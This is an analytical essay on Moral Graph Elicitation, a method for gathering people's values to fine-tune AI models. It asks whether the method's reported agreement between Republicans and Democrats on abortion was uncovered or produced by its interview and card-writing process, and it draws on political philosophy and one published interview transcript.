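# Does asking people how they choose well uncover shared values or only make them look shared?

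## How moral graph elicitation asks about values

Moral graph elicitation (MGE) collects people's values so that developers can train AI models on them. A chatbot interviews each participant about what they pay attention to when they choose well, a language model summarizes the answer on a short card, and participants then vote on which cards are wiser. MGE's designers tried it on 500 Americans in 2023, with abortion among the topics, and reported that Republicans and Democrats converged. They think slogans and ideology had hidden an agreement that already existed. Another possible explanation is that the question produces the apparent agreement, because people describing their own experience use the therapeutic language of feelings, personal growth and self-understanding. Two answers in that language can sound alike even when the speakers want opposite things done about abortion.

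### The 2023 trial

MGE comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that Joe Edelman co-founded. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces Edelman as a philosopher, sociologist and entrepreneur who also co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. OpenAI paid for the trial. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) invited applications for ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Winners had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 20, 2023, which explains the trial's size and perhaps its speed. OpenAI also encouraged them to measure outcomes such as participant satisfaction and shifts in polarization. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

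Edelman and a colleague, Oliver Klingefjord, described the design that August in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which gave the method its first name. The institute published results in October in *OpenAI x DFT*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced the name MGE and the formal definitions in March 2024. Ryan Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI for most of that work. The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

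Each participant picked one of three messages that ChatGPT might receive. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and sits at the computer all day. The third is a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The interviewing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, invited participants to help work out how ChatGPT should respond and to say what it should consider, but did not require them to say whether abortion is wrong.

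### The interview

The designers wanted values in a sense drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, rather than the rules, goals or slogans with which most people answer a question like that. Taylor wrote in the 1970s about strong evaluation. On his account, people do not only want some things more than others; they also judge their options in a language of worth, as noble or base, profound or superficial, and they take those judgments to reflect who they are. From this, Klingefjord and colleagues first define values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend will look for one that is open and allows some intimacy. Only the wish for intimacy reflects what this person cherishes, so only that criterion counts as a value.

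In MGE, an attentional policy is something a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well, and not only as a means to an end. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. This definition makes finer distinctions than everyday speech does. In a July 2024 talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord described three people who all choose to be honest. One attends to how the words feel in the body, another to whether listeners might take them to mean something stronger, and the third to whether rigorous methods back them up. A survey item on honesty would record one value for all three people, while MGE would record three.

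The chatbot has four ways of getting from a first answer to policies of this sort. It usually starts with similar choices, and asks what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value in question. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable. If the participant gets stuck, it can ask for a personal story about living by the value. If they have no story, it can ask them to think of somebody they admire and say what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot is also instructed to check that the policies matter to the participant for their own sake. About 97% of participants got as far as a card, including some who opened with "Abortion is murder".

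The designers call that opening line an ideological statement, meaning one that aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. This definition covers any claim about what the law should permit, however carefully the speaker has thought it through. To score how ideological the first replies were, the team used a prompt that also counted strong judgments about other people's lives, and it is hard to give a moral answer about abortion without making such a judgment.

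A language model then turns the conversation into a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of attentional policies. The card "Inspiring Discipline", from the homework scenario, lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied. (What happens to a person's statements on the way to the card is a subject of its own, and the 2024 paper prints one full transcript.)

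The model words the cards to make it "easier for multiple people from different ideologies to embrace the same card", as the Meaning Alignment Institute explained in its August 2023 design post. In the post's extreme example, a participant names "white supremacy", which is not a value by the MGE definition, so the interviewer looks for a relatable underlying motive that the participant can endorse on reflection, such as protecting one's community. Many people who detest white supremacy could endorse that card too. Edelman and Klingefjord listed "leading the witness" among the pitfalls to watch for, because the chatbot could inspire cards that do not represent a person's true position, or plant values that serve whoever runs the system. They also wrote, much as a critic might, that the method makes debate less heated partly by limiting its vocabulary and scope.

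### From cards to a graph

The software merges some cards before anyone votes. After the model drafts a card, and before the participant sees it, the software searches the pool for an existing card with similar attentional policies and uses a prompt to check whether the two are the same value. If they are, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. The written criteria for a match are strict. A person following one card would have to attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other, and each author would have to feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. But a language model decides whether two cards meet these criteria, and the first card a participant sees for "their" value may have come from someone else's interview. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards.

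Participants next looked at a handful of other people's cards and marked the ones they thought wise to apply in their chosen scenario. The team had mixed in cards from the other two scenarios, to see whether values carry over from one situation to another. They did. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw them, and cards from elsewhere 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as evidence that the cards generalize. It can also make a reader uneasy, because a card that came out of a conversation about homework or riot weapons seems to have served just as well for abortion, and such a card cannot hold much of what is particular to abortion. (The software had picked cards close in theme to the participant's own, so the comparison is not a clean one either way.)

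The graph is built from votes on pairs of cards, a step that draws on the work of Ruth Chang, a philosopher of hard choices. Chang argues that when two values conflict, a more comprehensive value can sometimes include both and explain when each should come first. For example, honesty and tact conflict when a friend asks for your opinion on a bad poem, but respect for the friend might include both and help you decide how frank to be. MGE combines this idea with Taylor's view that moral learning is a series of local improvements that need no ultimate principle behind them. Value A is wiser than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with other concerns.

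Few participants could apply that definition without help, so the software gives them transition stories. GPT-4 takes two related cards, identifies what both are about, what the move from one to the other clarifies, and how each attentional policy changes as a result, then writes a short first-person account. In one story, the narrator is exhausted from forcing themselves through routines, becomes absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend, and now sees that curiosity leads to achievement more enjoyably than discipline does. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the narrator had become wiser. The team wrote its prompts so that the stories would imply a gain in wisdom, and the 2024 paper lists the influence of a convincing story among its limitations.

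Moving from one value to another is not always a plausible gain. Participants saw a move from discipline to curiosity as progress toward the same end. They judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be better than the other, since a parent who moves from one to the other has decided that something else matters.

Where enough participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a context, such as "when the user is in distress", the software records an edge. (How many votes that takes is a matter for the section on counting.) Values cards and edges together make the moral graph. Formally it is a collection *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges, and MGE is a function that takes the scenarios and users and returns the rest:

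MGE: (*S*, *U*) → (*C*, *V*, *E*)

The team finds the winning values by running PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, over the graph's edges. A vote for one value then passes some weight to any value that others judged wiser. The graph ranks things to consider rather than answers to the scenario, so a model trained on it would have to write the reply to the girl itself.

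### The claim of convergence

In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute said that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values ChatGPT should use, "despite having different views about abortion itself". Members of the two parties initially gave the chatbot slightly different values. They converged at the next step, when a Republican and a Democrat who had voted for different values both judged a third value wiser than their own. Edelman and Klingefjord searched their data specifically for such cases. They concluded that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion created by ideological commitments. Their example is a World Values Survey item on whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The survey never asks people why they answer as they do, and Edelman and Klingefjord suspect the reasons would overlap more than the answers. This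 is conjecture, since nobody interviewed the survey's respondents.

The 2024 paper claims that values converged on contentious topics across the political spectrum, but cautions that the same might not hold in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. Edelman returned to the claim in an October 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), saying that some participants start by calling abortion murder and within five or eight minutes give a very different account of what they think is important.

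Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) use the abortion scenario as their case study in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a program for aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them. They argue that a method that collected preferences would produce a divisive ranking of keeping the baby over abortion, and one that collected free text would produce "pro-life" and "pro-choice". People in the MGE trial who wanted ChatGPT to say no on biblical grounds turned out, on reflection, to care about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. This version leaves out the party labels and relies more on the claim that the values are free of ideology. It is also more ambitious, suggesting that moral graphs could one day guide AI agents that act as democratic representatives and respond to new situations without polling anyone.

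How can a topic like abortion yield a coherent graph at all? Klingefjord and colleagues say that the process avoids value conflicts in four ways:

1. Many conflicts are illusory because one of the "values" is really something else, such as a slogan. The value that led someone to the slogan may not conflict with the other side's value.
2. Some are illusory because the two values belong to different contexts.
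3. When a conflict is real, there is often a balancing value that both sides can accept as wiser than the one they started with.
4. When there is no such value, the team leaves the conflict out, and the graph makes no recommendation on that point. They say this is rare, about 4% of the time.

These points do not all carry the same weight as evidence. The claim that slogans are not values follows from the definition, so no result of the trial could have counted against it. The trial could show whether the values behind the slogans conflict less than the slogans do. But Edelman and colleagues allow that a slogan can be shorthand for a complex position on resource allocation, community safety or child welfare, and a card made of personal attentional policies may not preserve that position. Leaving a conflict out of the graph keeps the graph coherent whatever people think. The balancing value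 is more informative, because participants were free to reject it and often did not.

Cross-party agreement about chatbots may also be easier to get than the claim suggests. OpenAI reports that another of the ten teams, Collective Dialogues, produced policy guidelines for AI assistants, including some on vaccine information, and that every one had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. That team was looking for proposals with broad support, so high figures are unsurprising, but it got them by asking about policies rather than values. Agreement between the parties in the MGE trial is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that slogans had been the obstacle.

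### Considerations, priorities and verdicts

"Agreement" can mean at least three things here. One participant could believe abortion is wrong and another that the decision belongs to the girl, yet both may accept that it matters whether she has wiser, older people to talk to and whether she makes her own choice without anyone imposing an agenda. They would then agree on considerations. Participants in the trial produced attentional policies much like these. If the older people she trusts all tell her to keep the baby, she does not want to, and both participants say her own judgment should win, they also agree on priorities. They could still disagree on the verdict, such as whether ChatGPT should tell her how to find a clinic.

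MGE mostly asks about considerations. Edelman and Klingefjord wrote in the trial report that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond but can agree much more on the "slightly more abstract question" of what it should take into account. The votes on which values are wiser come closer to asking about priorities, because a balancing card can specify when one concern should give way to another. But if a card names both concerns without specifying how to weigh them, the people who vote for it have again agreed only on considerations.

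Considerations are useful because a model that takes into account the girl's mentors and her autonomy will probably write her a better reply than one that ignores both. But the model has to write a reply, which will settle whatever the participants left open.

### Uncovered or produced

If people already agreed before the interview, its exact phrasing should not matter much. Researchers could ask a similar sample what ChatGPT should say to the girl, or what she owes to other people. They could also use a different language model, or run the stories backward, from curiosity to discipline. Much the same values should still come out on top, with Republicans and Democrats about as close together. If the agreement appears under one phrasing but weakens under others, the phrasing produced it. Commenting on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, which announced the 2024 paper,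 one reader said their biggest question was whether the team had data on what happens when the process changes "along sensible-seeming axes". The closest the paper comes is two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Polis, a platform where users vote on one another's comments. But those studies compared how participants rated the two processes, which does not test whether the agreement depends on phrasing. A proper test would also need a group that answers the same wording twice, because OpenAI notes that many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed from one day to the next.

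Edelman and colleagues criticize rival methods that rely on free text because, once people are accepting options that a model suggested, there is no clear way to tell whether their satisfaction reflects good elicitation or subtle manipulation. They expect a structured definition of values to guard against this. But a values card is also text that a model suggests and a person accepts, so participants' approval of their own cards can't show which of the two occurred.

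People may also learn from the process. The transition stories borrow from deliberative democracy, in which participants hear each other's reasons and sometimes change their minds. Agreement reached this way would be real, but it would be new rather than previously hidden by slogans. It should still pass the same test of wording, since a parent who gives up on discipline for a good reason should find that reason just as good in plainer language.

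If the interviews uncovered real agreement, it should also carry over to hard choices. One test would be to show Republicans and Democrats who endorsed the same card two possible replies to the girl, each favoring a different concern on the card, and see whether they choose alike more often than people who were never interviewed. If they don't, they may still have sincerely agreed on what to consider, without agreeing on what to do when those considerations conflict. Edelman and Klingefjord planned a related check, in which they would generate replies from the cards and ask participants whether the replies represented their values as they meant them. On Manifund, a site for funding research projects, the team proposed to spend four to six months producing a model trained on a moral graph. When the 2024 paper came out, they did not yet know whether users would prefer such a model. They had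 already warned in the trial report that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disagreed with.

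## Whether agreement reached this way resolves conflict or leaves it out

Before they had any results, MGE's designers, Edelman and Klingefjord, said that nobody should use it to settle a contest of power. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design post, under the heading "When Not to Use It", they separate two things people want from democracy. Sometimes a group faces a hard choice and wants to pool its members' wisdom, because nobody could find a good answer alone. At other times people want to decide who wins and who loses, for instance to stop rulers from getting their way at everyone else's expense. Edelman and Klingefjord built MGE for the first purpose.

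They designed it to filter out such contests at three points. The interview removes collective goals, such as a change in the law, and keeps values. When participants pick from other people's cards, the on-screen instructions are to choose the wise ones, which discourages them from picking whatever serves their own group. When they compare cards, they have to judge which is more comprehensive, and that question assumes some balance exists that everyone could accept.

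Edelman and Klingefjord write that the filtering is acceptable if most problems have win-win solutions. Abortion law does not seem to have one. If the law permits abortion at ten weeks, people who think the fetus has a right to life lose, and if the law forbids it, women who want an abortion lose. The trial's participants considered a narrower question, a chatbot's reply to one girl, and it is easier to imagine a reply that both sides could accept. So the filter may suit that task, but it becomes a problem when the team draws conclusions from the results about political disagreement in general.

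The designers did plan a check for contests of power that slip through. They expect people in such a contest to work around the filters, by submitting cards meant to beat the other side's and by calling their own group's card the more comprehensive one. Group A would then vote that card 1 is wiser than card 2, group B would vote the opposite, and the arrows in the graph would form a cycle. When that happens, the software should delete the edges involved and erase the votes, and people should take the dispute to some other mechanism. Klingefjord and colleagues still had no answer to cycles within MGE itself in 2024. They suggest voting, or separate models for the groups that disagree. (The trial's graph contained only one small cycle.)

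This check catches only people who resist the interview. A participant who cooperates may open with "Abortion is murder", answer every question sincerely and end up with a card about finding the girl a mentor. Nothing on that card opposes anyone, so votes on it are unlikely to produce a cycle. GPT-4 also picks which cards to compare, and it is prompted to look for pairs in which one card could be a wiser version of the other, so two cards that pull in opposite directions may never be compared. A graph with few cycles could mean that people rarely disagreed about values, or that the interview had removed the disagreement beforehand.

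In the design post, Edelman and Klingefjord also list risks that affect who gets a good card. Besides the danger that the chatbot steers participants' answers, they name introspection bias. Articulating a value takes more self-examination than stating a preference, so the process may give introspective people more say. They also worry that the interview could work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, who might get worse cards because of their English or their schooling, or give up in frustration. Better interviewing could reduce these inequalities, but it would not change the filter on political claims, which keeps a careful argument for a legal ban out of the graph as much as it does a slogan.

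### The critique in steps

Nobody appears to have published a full critique of MGE on these grounds. The closest remark about MGE itself comes from a reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, who praised the paper and hoped that future projects would "try to tackle moral conflict". But most of the pieces are in print, in the designers' own writing, in an interview with Edelman and in older arguments about deliberation. Put together, they run as follows:

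1. MGE does not count claims that one law or political order is better than another as values.
2. When a participant makes such a claim, the interviewer looks for something else to write on the card.
3. People who fight about abortion are fighting largely about such claims, for example whether the state may forbid it.
4. Participants therefore never vote on much of what divides them.
5. Hence their agreement about the cards cannot show that the political conflict was an illusion.

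The designers accept the first two steps. Edelman and colleagues state that MGE filters out preferences that stem from ideological affiliation. They can still reject the conclusion by arguing that a card records the value underlying the political claim. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks flat organizations are right and hierarchies wrong. This person might value hearing out people with little power, or might value efficiency and believe, with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that large hierarchies are inefficient. If political positions come from values in this way, people who agree on the values have less to fight about than they thought.

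Sometimes, though, no value lies beneath a rule. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that people also adopt an ideology because of peer pressure, or because they like sharing a cause with others. According to a footnote in the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial report, the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The resulting card may be honest, but it has no connection with the rule, so we can't learn anything about the dispute over the rule from another person's vote for the card. Edelman and Klingefjord do not say how often this happened.

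Even a real underlying value does not by itself determine a political position. Suppose two people both look out for those who cannot protect themselves, but one counts the fetus among the vulnerable and the other counts only the girl. Their cards could be identical, and the software would be right to merge them, but they would disagree about abortion as much as before, because they never disagreed about whether to protect the vulnerable.

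Edelman and colleagues also defend the restriction by arguing that it concerns only the form of values and leaves their content open. They compare structured models of value, including MGE, to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but lets them say what they like. However, a format with no place for claims about law excludes a subject that some of their own examples address. One example of the reasoning they think lists of preferences fail to capture is a person who defends free speech because it enables truth-seeking and democratic deliberation, which is an ideological statement by MGE's definition.

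They also treat the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as moral progress, which a model built on preferences would register as an arbitrary shift. An abolitionist's main claim was about the law, though. An MGE interview might have turned it into a card about noticing another person's dignity, and a slaveholder who prided himself on his kindness might have endorsed that card and kept his slaves. (The wider program that Edelman and colleagues propose does cover norms, meaning shared rules, as well as values. Some later method might record what MGE drops.)

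None of this shows that participants were insincere, or that the chatbot attributed views to them that they didn't hold. An opponent of abortion may well discover during the interview that the girl's own conscience matters more to them than they had realized. After discovering this, they could want a ban, oppose one, or have no idea what the law should be.

### Greenberg's objections and Edelman's replies

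In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), host Spencer Greenberg raised two objections of this kind with Edelman. Edelman had been explaining how to word a value so that people on both sides accept it. He said the slogan "My Body, My Choice" was designed to set people against each other. Part of the value behind it, he said, is that people know things about their own lives that nobody else does, and that they grow by wrestling with their own decisions. He finds that the value stops being politically divisive when he words it this way.

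Greenberg replied that the new wording removes the conclusion, since it describes a process of deciding without saying whether abortion is okay. Edelman agreed and said this omission was important. He said that people disagree about policy partly because preferences vary much more widely than values do, but that agreeing on values helps them agree on outcomes later. In a good deliberation, he said, people find one another's values inspiring and then change their minds about what to do.

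Unlike the definition of a value, this reply makes a prediction. Edelman's evidence for it is an online session he ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. A group first argued about COVID policies, split into camps and grew distrustful. He then asked what each person found meaningful in living through the pandemic, such as keeping grandparents safe, and how they could help each other live that way. Half an hour after arguing, they were brainstorming together.

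It is a nice result, but the task had changed along with the mood. The group began with rules that would bind everybody and ended with favors that volunteers could do for each other. People who disagree about whether to close the schools can still offer to shop for someone's grandmother. Edelman did not report that anyone's view of the policies had changed, and he had no comparison group. He describes the general principle as setting aside, at first, what we care about other people doing. In the abortion dispute, that is nearly everything people disagree about. "At first" suggests returning to those concerns later, which did not happen in the 2023 trial.

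Greenberg's other objection was that people can understand why others hold a value, such as honesty for its own sake, without caring much about it themselves. In politics, the same people might insist that the other side's concern has no merit. Agreement in the interviews could then mean only that people are more generous when they aren't asked to give anything up.

Edelman accepted that this explains part of the result. He added that a value often seems weak to people because they have not been in situations where it matters. Doctors, lawyers and parents learn values that others have not needed, and asking people what they would do in those roles can help them see why those values matter. This seems right for someone without children who is considering the homework scenario. It helps less when two people both picture the situation vividly and still weigh it differently.

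Greenberg pressed the point by saying that some people he knows think dying instantly and painlessly would be the worst thing that could happen to them, while others would mind only the effect on the people they left behind. Edelman doubted that this was a difference in values as he uses the word. He said that some people find security meaningful and others daring, and that most can relate to both, "but the amounts will be different".

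Most political conflicts depend on how much weight people give to each value. Two people can care about both a woman's freedom and the life of a fetus, but weigh them differently and end up on opposite sides of every vote on abortion. A values card lists what a person attends to, but not how much weight they give it. This objection therefore stands, and Edelman came close to conceding it. Yet when Greenberg later asked whether the result meant widespread agreement on how to decide particular cases, Edelman said it did. His earlier answers do not support that. Near the end, he also said that once people know how they want to live, they still face a big question about what kind of society would let them. That remark does not support his claim either, because political parties exist largely to argue about that question.

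### Theories that defend conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued that people are not better off when political conflict is left out. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she held that reasoning together will never remove antagonism from politics, because every consensus rests on some balance of power and excludes somebody. She thought democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but respect each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. She warned that when politics offers no real contest between positions, people lose interest or gather around identities and moral absolutes that leave no room for compromise.

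Mouffe could accept nearly everything in a moral graph. People who agree that the girl's conscience and her elders' experience both matter, and who then fight about what follows, are behaving as she hopes. But she could not accept Edelman and Klingefjord's interpretation of the graph, that the fight itself was partly an illusion. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems that mediate between people should keep genuine value conflict visible. Still, Mouffe's theory cannot refute the trial, because she assumes that antagonism is permanent. A good study that found no antagonism on some question would be evidence against her on that question.

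In *Societal and technological progress*, an argument aimed at AI developers, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the assumption that rational people will end up with the same beliefs and values, given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people who disagree live side by side. For example, members of opposing parties can pass a law together by following the legislature's rules, without coming to share each other's values.

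Leibo and colleagues mainly criticize coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Moral graph elicitation (MGE) assumes much less. It surveys actual people, takes one context at a time and can leave their disagreements unresolved. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer a record of what people care about now, which anyone can inspect, to a machine's guess at what they would want after ideal reflection. And since Leibo and colleagues regard convergence as an empirical question, they can't dismiss a trial that reports some convergence.

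Two of Leibo and colleagues' points do apply to MGE. They distinguish disagreements that better information could resolve from those that come from incompatible ways of life, and MGE's designers treat slogans as if most disagreements were the first kind. They also warn that searching for one correct set of values can become coercive, because it makes views that do not fit the chosen model of value look illegitimate. Asking "That is a slogan, so what do you really care about?" is a mild form of this coercion. Leibo and colleagues suggest letting different communities shape the AI systems they use. Klingefjord and colleagues mention separate models only as a fallback for cycles, and the project originally aimed for a single model that Republicans and Democrats would both consider wise.

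Other critics object to how deliberation makes people talk. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that calls for calm, reasoned discussion of a common problem favor people whom others already listen to. She cited research showing that men and people of higher status talk more on juries. She proposed testimony instead, in which people give their views in their own words and have no duty to look for common ground. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young had made a related argument in *Communication and the Other* (1996). She thought deliberation rewards formal, general and unemotional speech, and she wanted to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

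MGE allows a kind of speech that older forms of deliberation kept out, but passes on a milder text in its place. The chatbot invites personal stories, accepts emotion, and talks to each participant alone, so no confident juror can interrupt. But testimony as Sanders meant it can be angry and accusatory, and the other participants in an MGE trial never hear it. They see only the card, with its conciliatory wording. The introspection bias that the designers worry about is close to Sanders's complaint, with self-examination in place of formal argument. Whether it favors particular groups depends on who is used to talking that way, which sociologists of therapeutic culture have studied.

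Young later raised a problem that better listening would not solve. In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), she imagined an activist who refuses to deliberate because powerful people have already set the agenda and the terms of discussion. Participants in the MGE trial could choose among three scenarios, all based on the assumption that ChatGPT should answer. If a participant said that no company's chatbot should advise a girl about abortion, the interviewer would treat that as a policy and look for the value behind it.

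### Theories that defend partial agreement

Charles Taylor's work offers the designers their best defense against the charge that the interview manufactures values. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argued that people's sense of what matters to them starts out partly confused, and that putting it into words helps to shape it. Some formulations are still truer than others, because people can deceive themselves. If he is right, a participant whose concern changed during the interview may have come to understand it better. The interview could then both uncover a value and help produce it, but Taylor's view still requires some way to tell a better formulation from one that only sounds better.

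Taylor gives less support to the filter on political claims, because he extended strong evaluation beyond private life. In *Cross-Purposes* (1989) he described citizens' attachment to governing themselves as a good they share, rather than only a means to their separate ends. A person who opposes abortion, or defends access to it, because of the kind of country they want to belong to may be making a strong evaluation in his sense. MGE's definition of ideology, which comes from other writers, excludes some of what he would have counted as a value.

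In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls showed how citizens with different religions and philosophies can genuinely agree on basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic and an atheist might both defend freedom of conscience, the Catholic because forced faith is worthless and the atheist because nobody should impose a religion. Their agreement is more than a truce, since each would keep to it even if their side grew stronger.

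A defender of MGE can borrow Rawls's idea that partial agreement is worth having. But Rawls's citizens agree about political arrangements and differ about what makes life worth living, while the trial's participants agreed about what matters in living well and left political arrangements open. Rawls also gave one reason why such agreement often fails to settle anything, which is that reasonable people can accept the same considerations and weigh them differently. In a footnote, he used the example of abortion. He thought that any reasonable balance of respect for human life, the continuation of society over time and the equality of women would give a woman a qualified right to abortion in early pregnancy. An opponent of abortion can accept all three values and still reject that balance. Rawls later wrote that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not meant as an argument.

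In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges and citizens often agree on a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it, and he thought this a sensible way for divided societies to get things done. Two people might support protecting an endangered species, one out of duty to nature and the other for the sake of medical research, without either having to convert the other. Sunstein noted that people can also agree on an abstract principle and differ over cases. For example, they know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The agreement in a moral graph resembles this second pattern, which can hold a constitution together but still leaves someone to decide the cases.

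What MGE achieves may be closer to meta-consensus, a term from the deliberation researchers Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) explains it as a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations map to people's preferences. Participants may disagree sharply about what to do and still understand why they disagree. By this standard, an interview that reveals an opponent's concerns is useful even if the conflict is real. However, MGE supplies only the considerations. A Republican who reads a Democrat's card learns what the Democrat attends to, but not how it leads the Democrat to support legal abortion.

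Sunstein gives us a different way to read Edelman and Klingefjord's example from the World Values Survey, the item on whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. Edelman and Klingefjord are right that an answer alone hides the reasons for it. A villager who wants more faith may be thinking of neighbors who look after one another, and a doctor who wants more science may be thinking of patients who would otherwise die. Each could readily approve of the other's reason.

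But asking why can also bring out disagreement that the answers concealed. Two people who both want more faith may want different faiths, or one may want comfort and the other obedience. Many people in Sunstein's examples get along because nobody asks for their reasons. The survey item is also about priority, since "too much" and "not enough" are judgments about how much weight something should get. So the villager and the doctor may approve of each other's reasons and still give the same opposing answers the next day.

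### What each side would need to show

The critique succeeds against the claim that political disagreement about abortion is wholly or largely an illusion. That claim needs evidence about the political positions, and MGE sets them aside before anyone votes. Nothing in Mouffe, Rawls or Sunstein rules out a more modest claim, that people on both sides share concerns missing from their slogans and will say so when asked. If the agreement holds up under other wordings, this modest claim would justify using the cards as a list of things for a chatbot to keep in mind.

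To defend more than that, the designers would have to measure whether participants' political positions change. They could ask participants what the law on abortion should be, and how strongly they feel about it, before the interview and again some weeks later. A comparison group could spend the same 15 minutes reading the best arguments from each side. If Edelman is right that shared values lead to shared outcomes, Republicans and Democrats who went through MGE should move closer together on the law than those who only read. The designers could also test whether cycles reveal conflicts of power by trying MGE on a dispute where interests plainly clash, such as one between farmers and a city over limited water. If that graph also has no cycles, the absence of cycles on abortion is only weak evidence that no conflict of power exists there.

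The critics also need to show that the filter accounts for much of the agreement, because it might not. A second trial could let each participant add one line to the card saying what they think the law should be, and leave everything else unchanged. If Republicans and Democrats then stopped voting for each other's cards, the agreement had depended on leaving that line out. But they might still judge a card wise while rejecting the added line. That would show that people can recognize wisdom in an opponent even when they can see the political claim, which is much more than most of the critics expect.

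## What the interviews turn people's statements into

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview from the 2023 trial, so readers can compare what a participant said about abortion with the card that entered the moral graph. This participant's opening message scored highest for ideology among all the answers about abortion. The team presents the interview as a success, saying the chatbot got past the rhetoric to what the person pays attention to.

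### One interview from start to finish

The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider when a Christian girl says she is thinking about an abortion. The participant answered that she should do what Jesus would want and not have one. They wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that having an abortion would be "committing murder."

The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, then asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values. The participant instead argued that God forbids killing, that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the commandment. The chatbot thanked them for their "personal perspective as a Christian" and again asked for an example of a hard decision that faith had guided.

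This time the participant told a story, but faith did not guide them in it. They had once thought they were pregnant. Although they were already a Christian, they would have had an abortion because they were in college and more concerned about themselves. The chatbot replied that they seemed to have been torn between their situation and their faith, though the participant had not mentioned being torn.

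When the chatbot asked what stood out about that time, the participant said they had since matured in their faith and changed their mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot inferred that they value "the process of maturation and reflection" and asked which feelings, thoughts or moments had been meaningful. But the participant had described turning away from a pro-choice view, and gave no sign of valuing changes of mind in general. Someone who had moved from pro-life to pro-choice could have received the same summary.

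Until then, the only feeling the participant had mentioned was the baby's pain. Now they recalled being scared and worried. They said they think about how others would feel, and that back then they had not fully considered the outcome of their actions. The chatbot turned this memory of fear into a habit, telling the participant that they pay attention to their own fear and worry when they make decisions, but it sounds more as if fear had misled them.

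The chatbot then asked whether these elements opened up new possibilities. The participant said they would if the participant remembered to look to the Bible, which they said tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. The chatbot added religious texts to its list, after feelings and outcomes, and asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes and repeated both phrases. The chatbot didn't mention the sacredness of life again after its first reply, and it never asked about the baby or the girl.

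### What reached the card

The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence", and its one-line summary is that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It lists four things to attend to: situations where religion guides the user's decisions, the loyalty and blessing the user feels when keeping to the religion's principles, actions in line with the user's faith, and the consequences of departing from it.

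| Claim in the participant's first message | On the card |
|---|---|
| Religious teaching should guide the girl's decision | Survives |
| The teaching to follow is that of Jesus | Softened to whatever religion the user has |
| She should not have an abortion | Gone, unless her own beliefs already forbid it |
| Life is sacred to God | Gone |
| The baby feels pain | Gone |
| The baby has a soul | Gone |
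| Abortion is murder | Gone, though the card mentions unspecified "consequences" |

For this participant, the main consequence of disobeying God here would be a death. A model that read the card could as easily interpret the consequence as guilt or trouble with the girl's church, so the card may change the last claim rather than only soften it.

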